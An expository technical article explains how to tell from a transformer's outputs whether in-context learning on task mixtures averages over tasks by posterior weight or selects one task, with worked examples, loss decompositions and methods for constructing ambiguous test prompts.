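# How to tell from a transformer's outputs whether it averages over tasks or selects one

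## The question and the experimental setting

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can pick up a rule from a few examples in their input and apply it to a new case. Sometimes the examples fit more than one rule. For example, a prompt might contain one worked example, the input (1, 1) with output 2, followed by a new input, (3, 1), whose output the transformer has to supply. Suppose the transformer was trained on two kinds of linear function, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight and add up the products. Half the training sequences used sparse functions, where most weights are zero. Here the second weight is always the zero one, to keep the arithmetic simple. The other half used dense functions, where both weights can take any value.

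Only one sparse function fits the example. Its weights are 2 and 0, and it turns (3, 1) into 6. Infinitely many dense functions also fit, because their weights only need to sum to 2, as 1 and 1 do, or 5 and −3. If both weights come from the same bell curve around zero, the best guess is 1 and 1, which gives 4 for the same input.

The transformer might use *hard selection*, or selection for short, which means giving the answer from the more probable kind of function, either 6 or 4, and ignoring the other. Or it might use *Bayesian model averaging*, or averaging, which means weighting each answer by the probability of its kind of function given the example, to get a number in between. The two strategies give nearly the same number once a prompt has plenty of examples, which is a large part of why researchers have described very similar trained networks in opposite ways.

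### Training a transformer on functions

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, a language model that has read two French words with their English translations will translate a third. With a real language model, it is hard to tell whether the model learned anything from such a prompt or only used it to identify something it had seen in training. It is also hard to determine the right answer to an ambiguous prompt, because nobody can write down the distribution of the training text.

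Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got around this by training transformers from scratch on numbers. For each training sequence they drew a random function *f* and some random inputs, computed the outputs, and arranged them as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. They trained the network to predict each output from everything before it, penalising the squared error. In the basic experiment, each input was a list of 20 numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and *f* was a linear function whose 20 weights came from the same distribution. The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It saw 64 new sequences at each of 500,000 training steps, so it trained on about 32 million different functions.

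The network's error on functions that were not in its training data stayed close to that of least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, whatever the number of examples. After 40 examples the error was 0.0006, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Memorizing the training functions can't explain this, because Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among all 32 million of them would still leave an error of about 0.2. A second network, trained on sparse functions with three nonzero weights out of 20, came close to Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with many zero weights. The network's error was 0.58 after five examples and 0.09 after ten, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso.

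One of their checks tested an ambiguous case within a single kind of function. They gave the dense-trained network a final input at right angles to every input in the examples, so the examples carried no information about the answer. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is then 0, the mean of all the possible answers, and the network's output was close to 0. Among functions of one kind, the network therefore behaved roughly as if it averaged over the candidates. Testing whether a transformer does the same across *kinds* of function requires a network trained on more than one kind.

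### Task mixtures and Bayes' rule

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, extended this setting by first drawing a family of functions for each training sequence, with fixed probabilities. They then drew a function from that family, drew the inputs, and continued as before. The sequence contains no label for the family. Their mixtures combined, among others, dense regression, sparse regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

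A *task* here is a family of functions, such as linear functions with two nonzero weights, together with a probability distribution over its members. Many papers instead call each single function a task. Training data built as described above is a *task mixture*. The examples in a prompt form the *context*, and the last input, whose output the model must predict, is the *query*.

How probable is each task, given the context? The answer needs two ingredients. The *prior* of a task is its share of the training sequences, one half each in the opening example. The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that the task gives to the outputs in the context, averaged over all the functions in the task, with each function counted as often as the task produces it. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The result is the *task posterior*:

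$$P(\text{task } i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\alpha_i \, p_i(\text{context})}{\sum_j \alpha_j \, p_j(\text{context})}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the prior of task *i* and $p_i$ its marginal likelihood. (For outputs that vary continuously, as in regression, $p_i$ is a probability density.)

Suppose every free weight in the opening prompt is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Under the sparse task, the output for (1, 1) is just the first weight, which has density 0.054 at 2. Under the dense task, the output is the sum of two weights, which has variance 2 and density 0.104 at 2. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability of the sparse task is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.104), or about 0.34, and that of the dense task is about 0.66. Both tasks contain functions that fit the example perfectly, so the dense task is more probable only because an output as large as 2 is less unusual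 under it.

Averaging now gives 0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 4 = 4.68. Selection gives 4.

### Picking an algorithm, or weighing the answers

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, describe what a transformer does with a task mixture as "in-context algorithm selection". On their account, a single network implements several learning algorithms, then selects and runs one that suits the prompt, much as a statistician looks at the data before choosing a method. They proved that such transformers exist, then trained networks to see whether something similar emerges.

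In one experiment, the outputs of a linear function carried random noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best method at each noise level is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the right penalty strength depends on the noise. A network trained on both levels came close to the best method for each, while networks trained on a single level did well on that level and worse on the other. A similar result held for a mixture of linear regression and linear classification. Bai and colleagues infer that a network that performs well on sufficiently diverse tasks will "likely be performing some level of in-context algorithm selection".

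In concurrent work, Panwar and colleagues argued that no such selection is needed. Training minimizes squared error, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible answers given the prompt. When the functions come from a task mixture, this mean is the average of each task's best answer, weighted by the task posterior. A network near the minimum of its training loss will therefore handle mixtures without deciding which task it faces. They write that recognition and solution are "intertwined". They tested this on a mixture of two regression tasks for which the exact average can be computed, and the trained network's errors almost matched those of the exact average. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reported that a transformer trained on a mixture of regression families closely tracks the exact Bayesian predictor for the mixture.

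The evidence of Bai and colleagues does little to distinguish averaging from selection. When the tasks are regression and classification, classification outputs take only two values, and a continuously distributed regression output practically never equals either of them. A single example therefore identifies the task, and from then on averaging and selection predict the same thing. When the tasks differ in noise level, the examples leave more doubt about the task, but the comparison uses errors averaged over many prompts, and a network that averages would also come close to the best method on each level. Bai and colleagues state that the optimal predictor for mixed noise levels is a mixture of ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data. Their "selection" is also much looser than hard selection, since even the mechanism in their proof can return a blend of several near-best candidates.

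The reply by Panwar and colleagues also claims more than their evidence supports. The weighted average combines the task posterior with the separate answers for each task. A network could work out the posterior in its early layers, compute the answers elsewhere, and multiply the two at the end. Its outputs would be identical to those of a network that does everything at once. Panwar and colleagues say they treated transformers as black boxes. A close match with averaging is therefore evidence that the network doesn't commit to one task, but it doesn't show whether recognising the task is a separate step inside the network.

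There are two disagreements. Outputs can settle whether the final answer draws on a single task or on several, but they mostly can't settle how the network organises the computation.

### What "model selection" means

The dispute is harder to follow because "model selection" has at least three meanings in this literature, only one of which is hard selection.

"Model selection" often means low error on every task in the mixture. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a network of the same design as Garg and colleagues' network on an equal mixture of dense functions and functions with two nonzero weights. It did about as well on each task as a network trained on that task alone, which they call near-optimal model selection. But on functions with around four nonzero weights, its predictions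 fell between those of the two specialised networks, and they concluded that the model was "not simply selecting a single function class". In their usage, a network can be good at model selection even when its outputs are a compromise.

Elsewhere the phrase refers to a correct posterior over tasks. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses functions on 16 symbols. Each function is either a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping, with equal priors. Any first input–output pair fits some rotation, so the posterior stays at 0.5. A second pair with the same shift has probability 1 under the rotation task and 1/15 under the arbitrary mapping, so the odds become 15 to 1 and the posterior of the rotation task rises to 0.938. A third pair with the same shift raises it to 0.995.

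Dalal and colleagues score the network by how closely its output matches the exact Bayesian prediction, which averages over tasks. After two pairs, this prediction puts about 0.94 of the probability on the symbol that the rotation implies and spreads the rest over the 13 other symbols still available. Hard selection would put all the probability on the implied symbol, so it would score lower. A perfect score for "model selection" in their sense therefore rules out hard selection.

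The third meaning is hard selection, or commitment, in which the network chooses one task and predicts from that task alone. Testing for it requires prompts on which choosing one task and averaging over several would give different outputs.

Related terms cause the same problem. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) uses "task selection" to mean a model's ability to identify the right task from the context, where a "task" is a single setting of the parameters. A model that averages over tasks can do this very well, because its posterior moves towards the right task as examples accumulate.

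### Why outputs come first

In these synthetic settings, the experimenter wrote the training distribution and so knows every prior and every family of functions. The experimenter can therefore compute the outputs that averaging and selection would each produce for a given prompt before running the network. In the opening example, these outputs are 4.68 and 4, and the experiment shows which one the network's output is closer to. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, similarly use the exact Bayesian predictor as a quantitative reference that an experiment can contradict. When their training data mixes several families, this reference averages the families' predictions by posterior weight, so the output of a network that selected one family too early would differ measurably from the reference.

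Examining a transformer's internals is slower than examining its outputs and requires a guess about what to look for. If the outputs show that several tasks contribute to the answer, there is little point in looking for a component that selects one and suppresses the others. Yadlowsky and colleagues similarly set aside the question of mechanism because they hold that the behaviour should be clearly documented first.

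To distinguish averaging from selection, the outputs must come from prompts that leave the task ambiguous. Under squared error, a predictor's extra expected loss over the Bayesian optimum equals its mean squared distance from the optimal prediction. On the opening prompt, selection is off by 0.68, which adds about 0.47 to the expected loss and would be easy to detect. But when one task has nearly all the posterior probability, selection adds almost no loss. If few ordinary test prompts are ambiguous, a network that selects can therefore have an average loss almost as low as that of a network that averages.

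## Writing down what each account predicts

Take two tasks, A and B, and let *w* be the posterior probability of task A given the context, which leaves 1 − *w* for task B. Someone who knew that the sequence came from task A would answer the query with some best guess *a*. Someone who knew that it came from task B would answer *b*. These guesses are the *component predictions*, and the rule that produces each of them is a *component predictor*. The two accounts then give

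$$\text{averaging: } wa + (1-w)b \qquad\qquad \text{selection: } \begin{cases} a & \text{if } w > 1/2 \\ b & \text{if } w < 1/2 \end{cases}$$

Both formulas use the same three quantities and differ only in how the output responds to *w*. If *a* and *b* stay fixed while *w* rises from 0 to 1, the output under averaging moves in a straight line from *b* to *a*, while under selection it stays at *b* until *w* reaches 1/2 and then jumps to *a*. A real network's output could also change more steeply than under averaging without jumping, and *sharpness* measures that steepness.

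When the network outputs probabilities instead of a number, *a* and *b* become probability distributions and the formulas stay the same. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one a fixed number of places earlier. That number, the lag, varies between sequences, so the network has to infer it. The best possible predictor in this setting is the average over lags, weighted by their posterior probabilities, although the paper describes the task as selecting the right lag. The average becomes equivalent to selecting the most likely lag only as the sequence grows without limit. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) also uses the term "selection mechanism" and gives a weighted average, in this case over the number of earlier symbols on which the next one depends.

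### Why both common losses favour averaging

Suppose the network outputs some number *c*. If task A generated the sequence, the expected squared error is $V_A + (a-c)^2$, where $V_A$ is the variance of the true answer within task A. The same holds for task B with $V_B$ and *b*. Weighting the two cases by their posterior probabilities and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{wV_A + (1-w)V_B}_{\text{within tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{w(1-w)(a-b)^2}_{\text{between tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(c - [wa + (1-w)b]\big)^2}_{\text{distance from the average}}$$

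The network controls only the last term, which is zero when *c* equals the weighted average and positive otherwise, so the weighted average is the unique minimizer.

Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* that transformers can compute this average when each task in the mixture is a single linear function with noisy outputs. Their construction adds up each function's squared errors on the context and passes the sums through a softmax, an operation in every transformer that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1. These weights are the task posterior, and the transformer uses them to average the functions' answers to the query.

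Cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks that output probabilities, charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the outcome that occurred. Write $\bar p = w\,p_A + (1-w)\,p_B$ for the average of the two component distributions. If the network outputs the distribution *q*, its expected loss is

$$-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y) \;+\; \sum_y \bar p(y)\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{q(y)}$$

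The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\bar p$ to $q$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So averaging is again the unique minimizer, as Feder and Urbanke state for their exact Bayesian predictor.

Both results hold on average over prompts drawn with the training priors. Feder and Urbanke point out that when a tester fixes some of the parameters, another predictor can beat the Bayesian one. For example, if every test prompt comes from task A and has *w* above 1/2, selection has a lower error than averaging because it always outputs *a*. A low error on such prompts therefore doesn't show that the network found the better strategy.

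### What selection costs

Setting *c* = *a* in the formula for squared error gives the cost of selecting task A:

$$(1-w)^2(a-b)^2$$

For the opening example, where selection rejects the sparse task, this is 0.342² × 2², the 0.47 found earlier. The extra error is largest at *w* = 1/2, where it is a quarter of the squared gap between the predictions. At *w* = 0.9 it is 1% of the squared gap, and at *w* = 0.99 it is 0.01%.

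With two tasks, committing to the more probable one adds less expected squared error than committing to the other, because the added error grows with the probability of the task left out. With three tasks, the most probable one isn't always the best choice. Barbieri and Berger (2004) showed in *Optimal predictive model selection* that when statisticians must choose one of three regression models for prediction, the posterior probabilities alone don't determine the best choice. Suppose three tasks have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and predict 0, 5 and 6. Their weighted average is 3.3. Compared with predicting that average, committing to the most probable task adds 3.3², or about 10.9, to the expected squared error, while committing to the task that predicts 5 adds only 1.7², or about 2.9.

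Under cross-entropy, selection can raise the loss far more. After one example in the rotation experiment by Dalal and colleagues, the two tasks are still equally probable. The rotation task then predicts one symbol with certainty, and the arbitrary mapping spreads its probability evenly over the 15 symbols not yet used. Their average gives 0.533 to the symbol that the rotation implies and 0.033 to each of the other 14. Selecting the arbitrary mapping raises the expected loss by 1.13 bits compared with predicting the average. Selecting the rotation makes the expected loss infinite, because it gives probability zero to symbols that turn up almost half the time. A softmax output can't be exactly zero, but a network that left a total of 0.001 for those 14 symbols would still have an expected loss about 3.7 bits higher than if it predicted the average.

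### A worked example

The opening example fixed which weight of the sparse function was zero. Without that simplification, the example is closer to the published experiments and still short enough to work out by hand.

Each function again has two weights, and its outputs have no noise. The sparse and dense tasks have equal priors. A dense function draws both weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2. A sparse function has one nonzero weight, equally likely to be the first or the second, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With these variances, the expected sum of the squared weights is the same under both tasks. The context is a single example with input (2, 1) and output *y*, and the query is (0, 1), so the right answer is the second weight.

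Under the dense task, *y* is twice the first weight plus the second. The variance of *y* is 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, and its covariance with the second weight is 0.5. The best guess for the second weight is therefore (0.5 / 2.5)*y*, or 0.2*y*.

The sparse task leaves two possibilities. If the first weight is the nonzero one, *y* has variance 4 and the answer to the query is 0. If it is the second, *y* has variance 1 and the answer is *y*. Let *r* be the probability that the second weight is the nonzero one, given *y* and the sparse task. Then, writing $N(y; v)$ for the normal density with mean 0 and variance *v*,

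$$r = \frac{N(y;1)}{N(y;1)+N(y;4)}$$

and the sparse prediction is *ry*. The marginal likelihoods of the two tasks are

$$p_{\text{sparse}} = \tfrac{1}{2}N(y;1)+\tfrac{1}{2}N(y;4), \qquad p_{\text{dense}} = N(y;2.5)$$

At *y* = 0.5, for instance, the three densities are 0.352 for variance 1, 0.193 for variance 4 and 0.240 for variance 2.5. The sparse task has marginal likelihood 0.273, which makes its posterior probability 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.240), or 0.53. Since *r* is 0.65, the sparse prediction is 0.32, and the dense prediction is 0.10. Averaging gives 0.22 and selection gives 0.32. The same steps give the other rows:

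| Output *y* in the context | Posterior of sparse task | Sparse prediction | Dense prediction | Averaging | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.40 | drops from 0.59 to 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

As *y* rises past 1.04, the output barely changes if the transformer averages over tasks, but falls by almost two thirds if it selects one. A tester could sweep *y* across this point and look for the drop.

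Near *y* = 2.35 the sparse and dense predictions are both 0.47, so averaging and selection agree there even though the posterior is split 0.43 to 0.57. An uncertain posterior isn't enough to tell them apart if both tasks give the same answer to the query. Selection jumps a second time near *y* = 3.48. Values of *y* that large are more common when the first weight is the only nonzero one, so the sparse task becomes more probable again and selection's prediction falls from 0.70 to 0.07.

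### How strongly training discourages selection

With the inputs in this example, selecting a task instead of averaging raises the expected squared error from about 0.37 to about 0.39, averaged over all the values of *y* that the two tasks produce. That is a 6% increase on a prompt about as ambiguous as a prompt with an example in it can be. If one position in 40 were like this and the others were unambiguous, selection would add about 0.0005 to the average loss.

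Ambiguity tends to disappear quickly in these experiments, as it did with the rotations of Dalal and colleagues. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* used mixtures of regression families. The error fell steeply over the first few examples, towards the error of a predictor that knew the family, though identifying the family took more examples when the outputs were noisier.

Training with squared error therefore pushes only weakly against selection when ambiguous prompts are rare. The proof that averaging is optimal can't replace a test, because a network could fall short of the optimum on the ambiguous prompts, which are the ones that matter here. But this doesn't mean that training favours selection, and the construction by Pathak and colleagues suggests that averaging is a natural thing for a transformer to compute. Cross-entropy can also push against selection much more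 strongly, since the penalty may be very large in the rare case where the rejected task was the right one.

The same arithmetic applies to reported gaps. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of symbol sequences. After four symbols, the loss of their four-layer networks was within 0.0052 bits of the exact average's loss in one run and 0.0025 in another. A tester would also need to know the gap for selection on the same sequences before treating these figures as evidence against it. If selection's gap were 0.1 bits, the figures would be strong evidence, but if it were 0.003 bits, they would be nearly worthless.

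### The uncertainty that selection leaves out

The middle term of the squared-error formula, *w*(1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*)², is the *between-task variance*, the part of the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing the task. For given predictions *a* and *b*, it is largest at *w* = 1/2. It is zero when the task is certain or when both tasks give the same prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (2026) interprets the corresponding term for statistical models in the same way: when it is small, the choice of model matters little for prediction.

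A network that averages whole distributions includes this variance in its output, while one that selects a task includes only the variance within that task, as if the task were certain. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Bayesian model averaging* that statisticians become overconfident in the same way when they pick one model and treat it as if it had generated the data.

Selection can give a wider distribution than averaging. At *y* = 1.04 in the worked example, the variance of the answer is 0.26 within the sparse task and 0.40 within the dense task. Averaging has a total variance of 0.37, which includes 0.04 of between-task variance. Selection has a variance of 0.26 just below the jump and 0.40 just above it. Its expected squared error is about 0.41 on both sides, so it is badly overconfident when it picks the sparse task and about right when it picks the dense one. A tester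 who measures only the spread of the outputs could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

This signature is available only when the network outputs a distribution. A network trained with squared error outputs a single number, and the best number is the mean, even if the mean is an unlikely answer. Panwar and colleagues give an extreme case, a mixture of two regression tasks in which the first weight is always 3 in one task and always −3 in the other. Before the network sees any examples, the averaging prediction uses a first weight of 0, which no function in either task has.

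A network that outputs probabilities doesn't have to compromise like this. At *y* = 1.04 in the worked example, the full average puts probability 0.21 on an answer of exactly 0 and 0.29 on an answer of exactly 1.04. The remaining 0.50 forms a bell curve centred on 0.21. The mean is 0.40, but the distribution has no peak there. A network that selected the dense task would output only the bell curve, while one that selected the sparse task would output only the spikes at 0 and 1.04, with probabilities 0.43 and 0.57. Since the sparse task produces two peaks on its own, several peaks in the output don't by themselves show that the network averages over tasks. The tester has to check whether the output contains the contributions of both tasks in the right proportions. A network that picks one task at random for each answer, which is called *posterior sampling*, would also show both contributions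 if the tester collected many answers to the same prompt.

### Selecting a task and selecting a function

The sparse task has two peaks because its prediction is an average over two functions. At *y* = 1.04, the sparse functions that fit the example have weights (0.52, 0) and (0, 1.04). Their outputs for the query are 0 and 1.04, and averaging them in proportions 0.43 and 0.57 gives the sparse prediction of 0.59. *Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications* describes the same two levels of averaging in general terms, one over parameter values inside each model and another over the models.

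A network could therefore select a task, or select both a task and a function within it. Just below *y* = 1.04, a network that averages over everything outputs 0.40. One that selects the sparse task but averages within it outputs 0.59. One that selects the sparse task and then the more probable of its two functions outputs 1.04. In the dense task, averaging over functions and selecting the most probable one give the same output, because the posterior over weights is a bell curve, whose peak and mean coincide.

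Evidence about whether a transformer averages over functions doesn't automatically carry over to whether it averages over tasks, or the reverse. Pathak and colleagues compared their trained transformers with the posterior mean and with a rule that picks the single function with the smallest squared error on the context. With noisy outputs, the transformers' answers were closest to the posterior mean, whatever the number of functions in the mixture. That is good evidence against picking one function. But each task in this experiment contains only one function, so it can't show what a transformer does with tasks that contain many. The experiment by Bai and colleagues with two noise levels has the reverse limitation. Ridge regression at a single noise level already averages over infinitely many linear functions, so a network that selected one noise level would still average over all those functions.

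What counts as a task also changes what selection predicts. Suppose the experimenter lists three tasks instead of two: dense functions, functions whose first weight is nonzero, and functions whose second weight is nonzero, with priors 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At *y* = 0.5 their posterior probabilities are 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34. The dense task is now the most probable, so selection gives 0.10 instead of 0.32. Averaging still gives 0.22, because the new division only regroups the terms in the same sum. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) makes the related point that averaging over separate models is no different in kind from integrating over the parameters of one.

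Both procedures generate the same distribution of sequences, so nothing in the training data favours one list over the other. A claim that a transformer selects tasks is therefore relative to a list of tasks, and the experimenter has to fix that list before looking at the outputs. An output of 0.10 at *y* = 0.5 would look like commitment to the less probable task if the list had two tasks, but it would be exactly what hard selection predicts if the list had three.

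## Building prompts that fit more than one task

An *ambiguous prompt* has a context that leaves at least two tasks with substantial posterior probability, and a query to which those tasks give different answers. Ordinary test prompts are seldom ambiguous, so a tester has to search for ambiguous ones. The search needs only *w*, *a* and *b*, so the tester can finish it before running the network.

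### Choose a mixture with a computable posterior

Mixtures are easiest to analyze when each task's marginal likelihood has a formula. In the rotation experiment by Dalal and colleagues, *k* pairs that share one shift have probability 1/16 under the rotation task and (16 − *k*)!/16! under the arbitrary mapping. Bayes' rule then gives each task's posterior probability from these likelihoods and the prior.

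If a task is a union of finitely many simple cases, the tester can enumerate them. Suppose a sparse function has 20 weights, of which exactly two are nonzero. There are 190 possible pairs of positions. For a given pair *S*, the outputs **y** in the context are jointly normal, with density

$$p_S(\mathbf{y}) = N\big(\mathbf{y};\; 0,\; vX_SX_S^\top + \sigma^2 I\big)$$

Here $X_S$ contains the two columns of the context inputs indexed by *S*, *v* is the variance of a nonzero weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outputs. The mean of the 190 densities is the marginal likelihood of the sparse task. Each pair gives a best guess for the query, and the sparse prediction is the average of these guesses weighted by $p_S$. The dense task needs only one density, computed with all 20 columns. The sparse task would need 1,140 densities with three nonzero weights and 184,756 with ten.

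A continuous parameter can often be replaced with a short list of values. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) trained networks on random smooth functions. One experiment used three noise levels and three length-scales, which set how quickly a function varies. The exact prediction for each of the nine combinations is a normal distribution, so the full average is a mixture of nine normals.

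If the Bayesian prediction has no closed form, the tester has to integrate numerically. Feder and Urbanke did this for their symbol sequences and included an error allowance with every Bayesian value they reported. It is better to avoid drawing a new mixture for every prompt, because the best prediction could then require a high-dimensional integral, as Pathak and colleagues point out.

A mistake in *w* would look like a finding about the network, so the calculation needs its own tests. One test is to generate many sequences, record which task produced each, and group the contexts by *w*. About 70% of the contexts with *w* near 0.7 should come from task A. A second test also checks *a* and *b*. Over the same sequences, the mean squared error of selection should exceed that of averaging by the mean of (1 − *w*)²(*a* − *b*)², apart from sampling error, where *w* is now the larger of the two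 posteriors.

### Score each prompt

Selection's output differs from the average by (1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*) if *w* is above 1/2, and by *w*(*b* − *a*) if it is below. In both cases the distance between the two accounts' predictions is

$$\text{score} = \min(w,\,1-w)\cdot|a-b|$$

For the opening example, this is the gap of 0.68 found earlier. The square of the score is the cost of selection.

Both factors matter because either can be zero while the other is large. Take the two tasks from the opening example, with standard normal weights and some noise in the outputs, and suppose every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The answer to the query (1, 0) is the first weight, which has the same distribution under both tasks. The two tasks therefore give identical predictions, and the score is 0 even if the context leaves them equally probable. Only the query (0, 1) can show whether the transformer averages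 or selects, because its answer is the second weight, which is always zero in the sparse task and usually nonzero in the dense one.

For a network that outputs probabilities, |*a* − *b*| becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two component distributions. Another experiment by Dalal and colleagues shows how much the score then depends on the query. They replaced the rotations with involutions, mappings that swap the 16 symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9 then 9 goes to 3. After two input-output pairs that involve four different symbols, the posterior probability of the involution task is 0.55. If the query is one of the earlier outputs, an involution allows only one answer, while the arbitrary mapping spreads its probability over 14 symbols, and the score is 0.42. If the query is a symbol that hasn't appeared yet, both tasks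 spread their probability over many of the same symbols, and the score is only 0.10.

Dalal and colleagues estimated the network's posterior only at queries of the first kind, where they could recover it exactly. They also built these queries into the training sequences by presenting an earlier output after every two new inputs.

### Sample from the training distribution

The tester should draw candidate prompts exactly as in training, score them, and keep those above a threshold. A sensible threshold is several times the network's usual distance from the exact prediction on prompts where averaging and selection agree. A prompt that scores 0.05 is little use if the network is typically off by 0.1.

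Keeping only high-scoring prompts doesn't bias the comparison. The score depends on the prompt alone, so the posterior is still correct for the prompts that remain, and averaging is still the best strategy on them. That would not hold if the tester chose prompts using the true function. Choosing them by the network's output would be worse, because it could produce whichever result the tester wanted.

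A handwritten prompt may be one that training would never produce, in which case it tests how the network behaves outside its training distribution. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of straight lines and sinusoids, then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic. Such a context fits neither task, though it may look ambiguous. Without noise, both marginal likelihoods are zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and neither averaging nor selection yields a prediction. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* bounds how much a network's distance from the Bayesian prediction can change when the inputs shift, and the bound loosens in proportion to the size of the shift.

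The number of candidates the tester needs depends on the mixture, but high scorers can be very rare. In the rotation experiment, only one of the 15 predictions in each sequence is much use. The first prediction, made with no examples, scores 0 because the tasks are equally probable but both spread their probability evenly over all 16 symbols. The second scores 0.47, the third at most 0.06, and every later one below 0.005. For dense and two-weight sparse regression without noise, only contexts with one or two examples can be ambiguous, because a third example practically always identifies the task. Sampling takes little compute, though, because the network doesn't have to run on the candidates the tester discards.

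### Choose the noise level

Noise in the prompt's example outputs keeps the task uncertain for longer, but it also makes the context less informative about the function, so the predictions under the different tasks become more similar. An intermediate noise level is therefore best.

The mixture with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is simple enough to show this exactly. Suppose the context contains one example with input (0, 1) and output *y*, and the query is (0, 1) again. The sparse task predicts 0 and the dense task predicts *y*/(1 + σ²). Averaging over all the values of *y* that the mixture produces gives:

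| Noise standard deviation σ | Average score | Prompts scoring above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 3% |

At σ = 0.1, you can usually tell from the output whether the second weight is zero. When you can't, *y* is so small that the two predictions are close. At σ = 5, the task stays uncertain, but the dense prediction is only *y*/26.

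The same table also covers longer contexts, because repeating the (0, 1) example *n* times, with fresh noise each time, is equivalent to dividing σ by √*n*. At σ = 1, four examples lower the share of prompts scoring above 0.2 from 44% to 26%, and a hundred lower it to zero. A tester therefore needs more noise to keep prompts ambiguous in longer contexts.

The network may need more training to reach the same accuracy when the answers it learns from are noisier. But if there is very little noise, the matrices in the exact calculation become nearly singular and rounding errors grow. Kang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their functions, where larger noise makes prediction harder but the linear equations easier to solve.

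### Three manipulations

A set of high-scoring prompts is enough for a basic test. Changing the prompts or the training data in a controlled way makes the test stronger, because we can then compare each account's predictions with a whole pattern of outputs.

**The tester can sweep one output, or label, in the context** while keeping everything else fixed. At each value the tester recomputes *w*, *a* and *b*, since all three usually change. Averaging should give a continuous curve, while selection should jump by |*a* − *b*| wherever *w* crosses 1/2. In the mixture with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), at σ = 0.5, the crossing is at *y* = 0.71. There averaging gives 0.28, while selection jumps from 0 to 0.57.

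The values need to be closely spaced around the crossing, or a steep curve will look like a jump. They should also stay within the range the mixture would plausibly produce given the rest of the context. Without noise, this sweep often fails because changing one output in a longer context rules out the sparse task.

**Keep the context and vary the query.** When inputs are drawn independently of the function, the query carries no information about the task, so *w* stays the same while *a* and *b* change. Averaging then predicts that

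$$\text{output} - b = w\,(a-b)$$

at every query. Plotted against *a* − *b*, the left-hand side gives a straight line through the origin with slope *w*. Selection predicts a slope of 1 if task A is more probable and 0 otherwise. A hundred queries on one context therefore give a hundred measurements of the same number, which makes the estimate much less sensitive to small errors in the network. It also catches a network that blends the tasks in different proportions for different queries, which neither account allows.

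Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the query in this way for lines and sinusoids. But they drew their contexts from a line, a cosine, or a sum of the two, so each context fit one task or neither. Varying the query the same way with a context that fits both tasks would distinguish averaging from selection.

**Change the task probabilities in training.** Let α be the prior of task A. Bayes' rule for two tasks can be written as

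$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{p_A(\text{context})}{p_B(\text{context})}$$

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 adds log 3, about 1.10, to the log odds of every prompt. If the network averages, its output should shift by the corresponding amount on all ambiguous prompts. If it selects, its output should change only where the shift makes *w* cross 1/2, so in a sweep the jump moves and the outputs on either side stay the same.

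In the opening example, raising the sparse task's share to 0.75 raises its posterior from 0.34 to 0.61. The prediction from averaging rises from 4.68 to 5.22, and the prediction from selection rises from 4 to 6. On a prompt where the posterior rises only from 0.1 to 0.25, the prediction from averaging still moves by 0.15 of the gap between the tasks' predictions, but the prediction from selection doesn't change.

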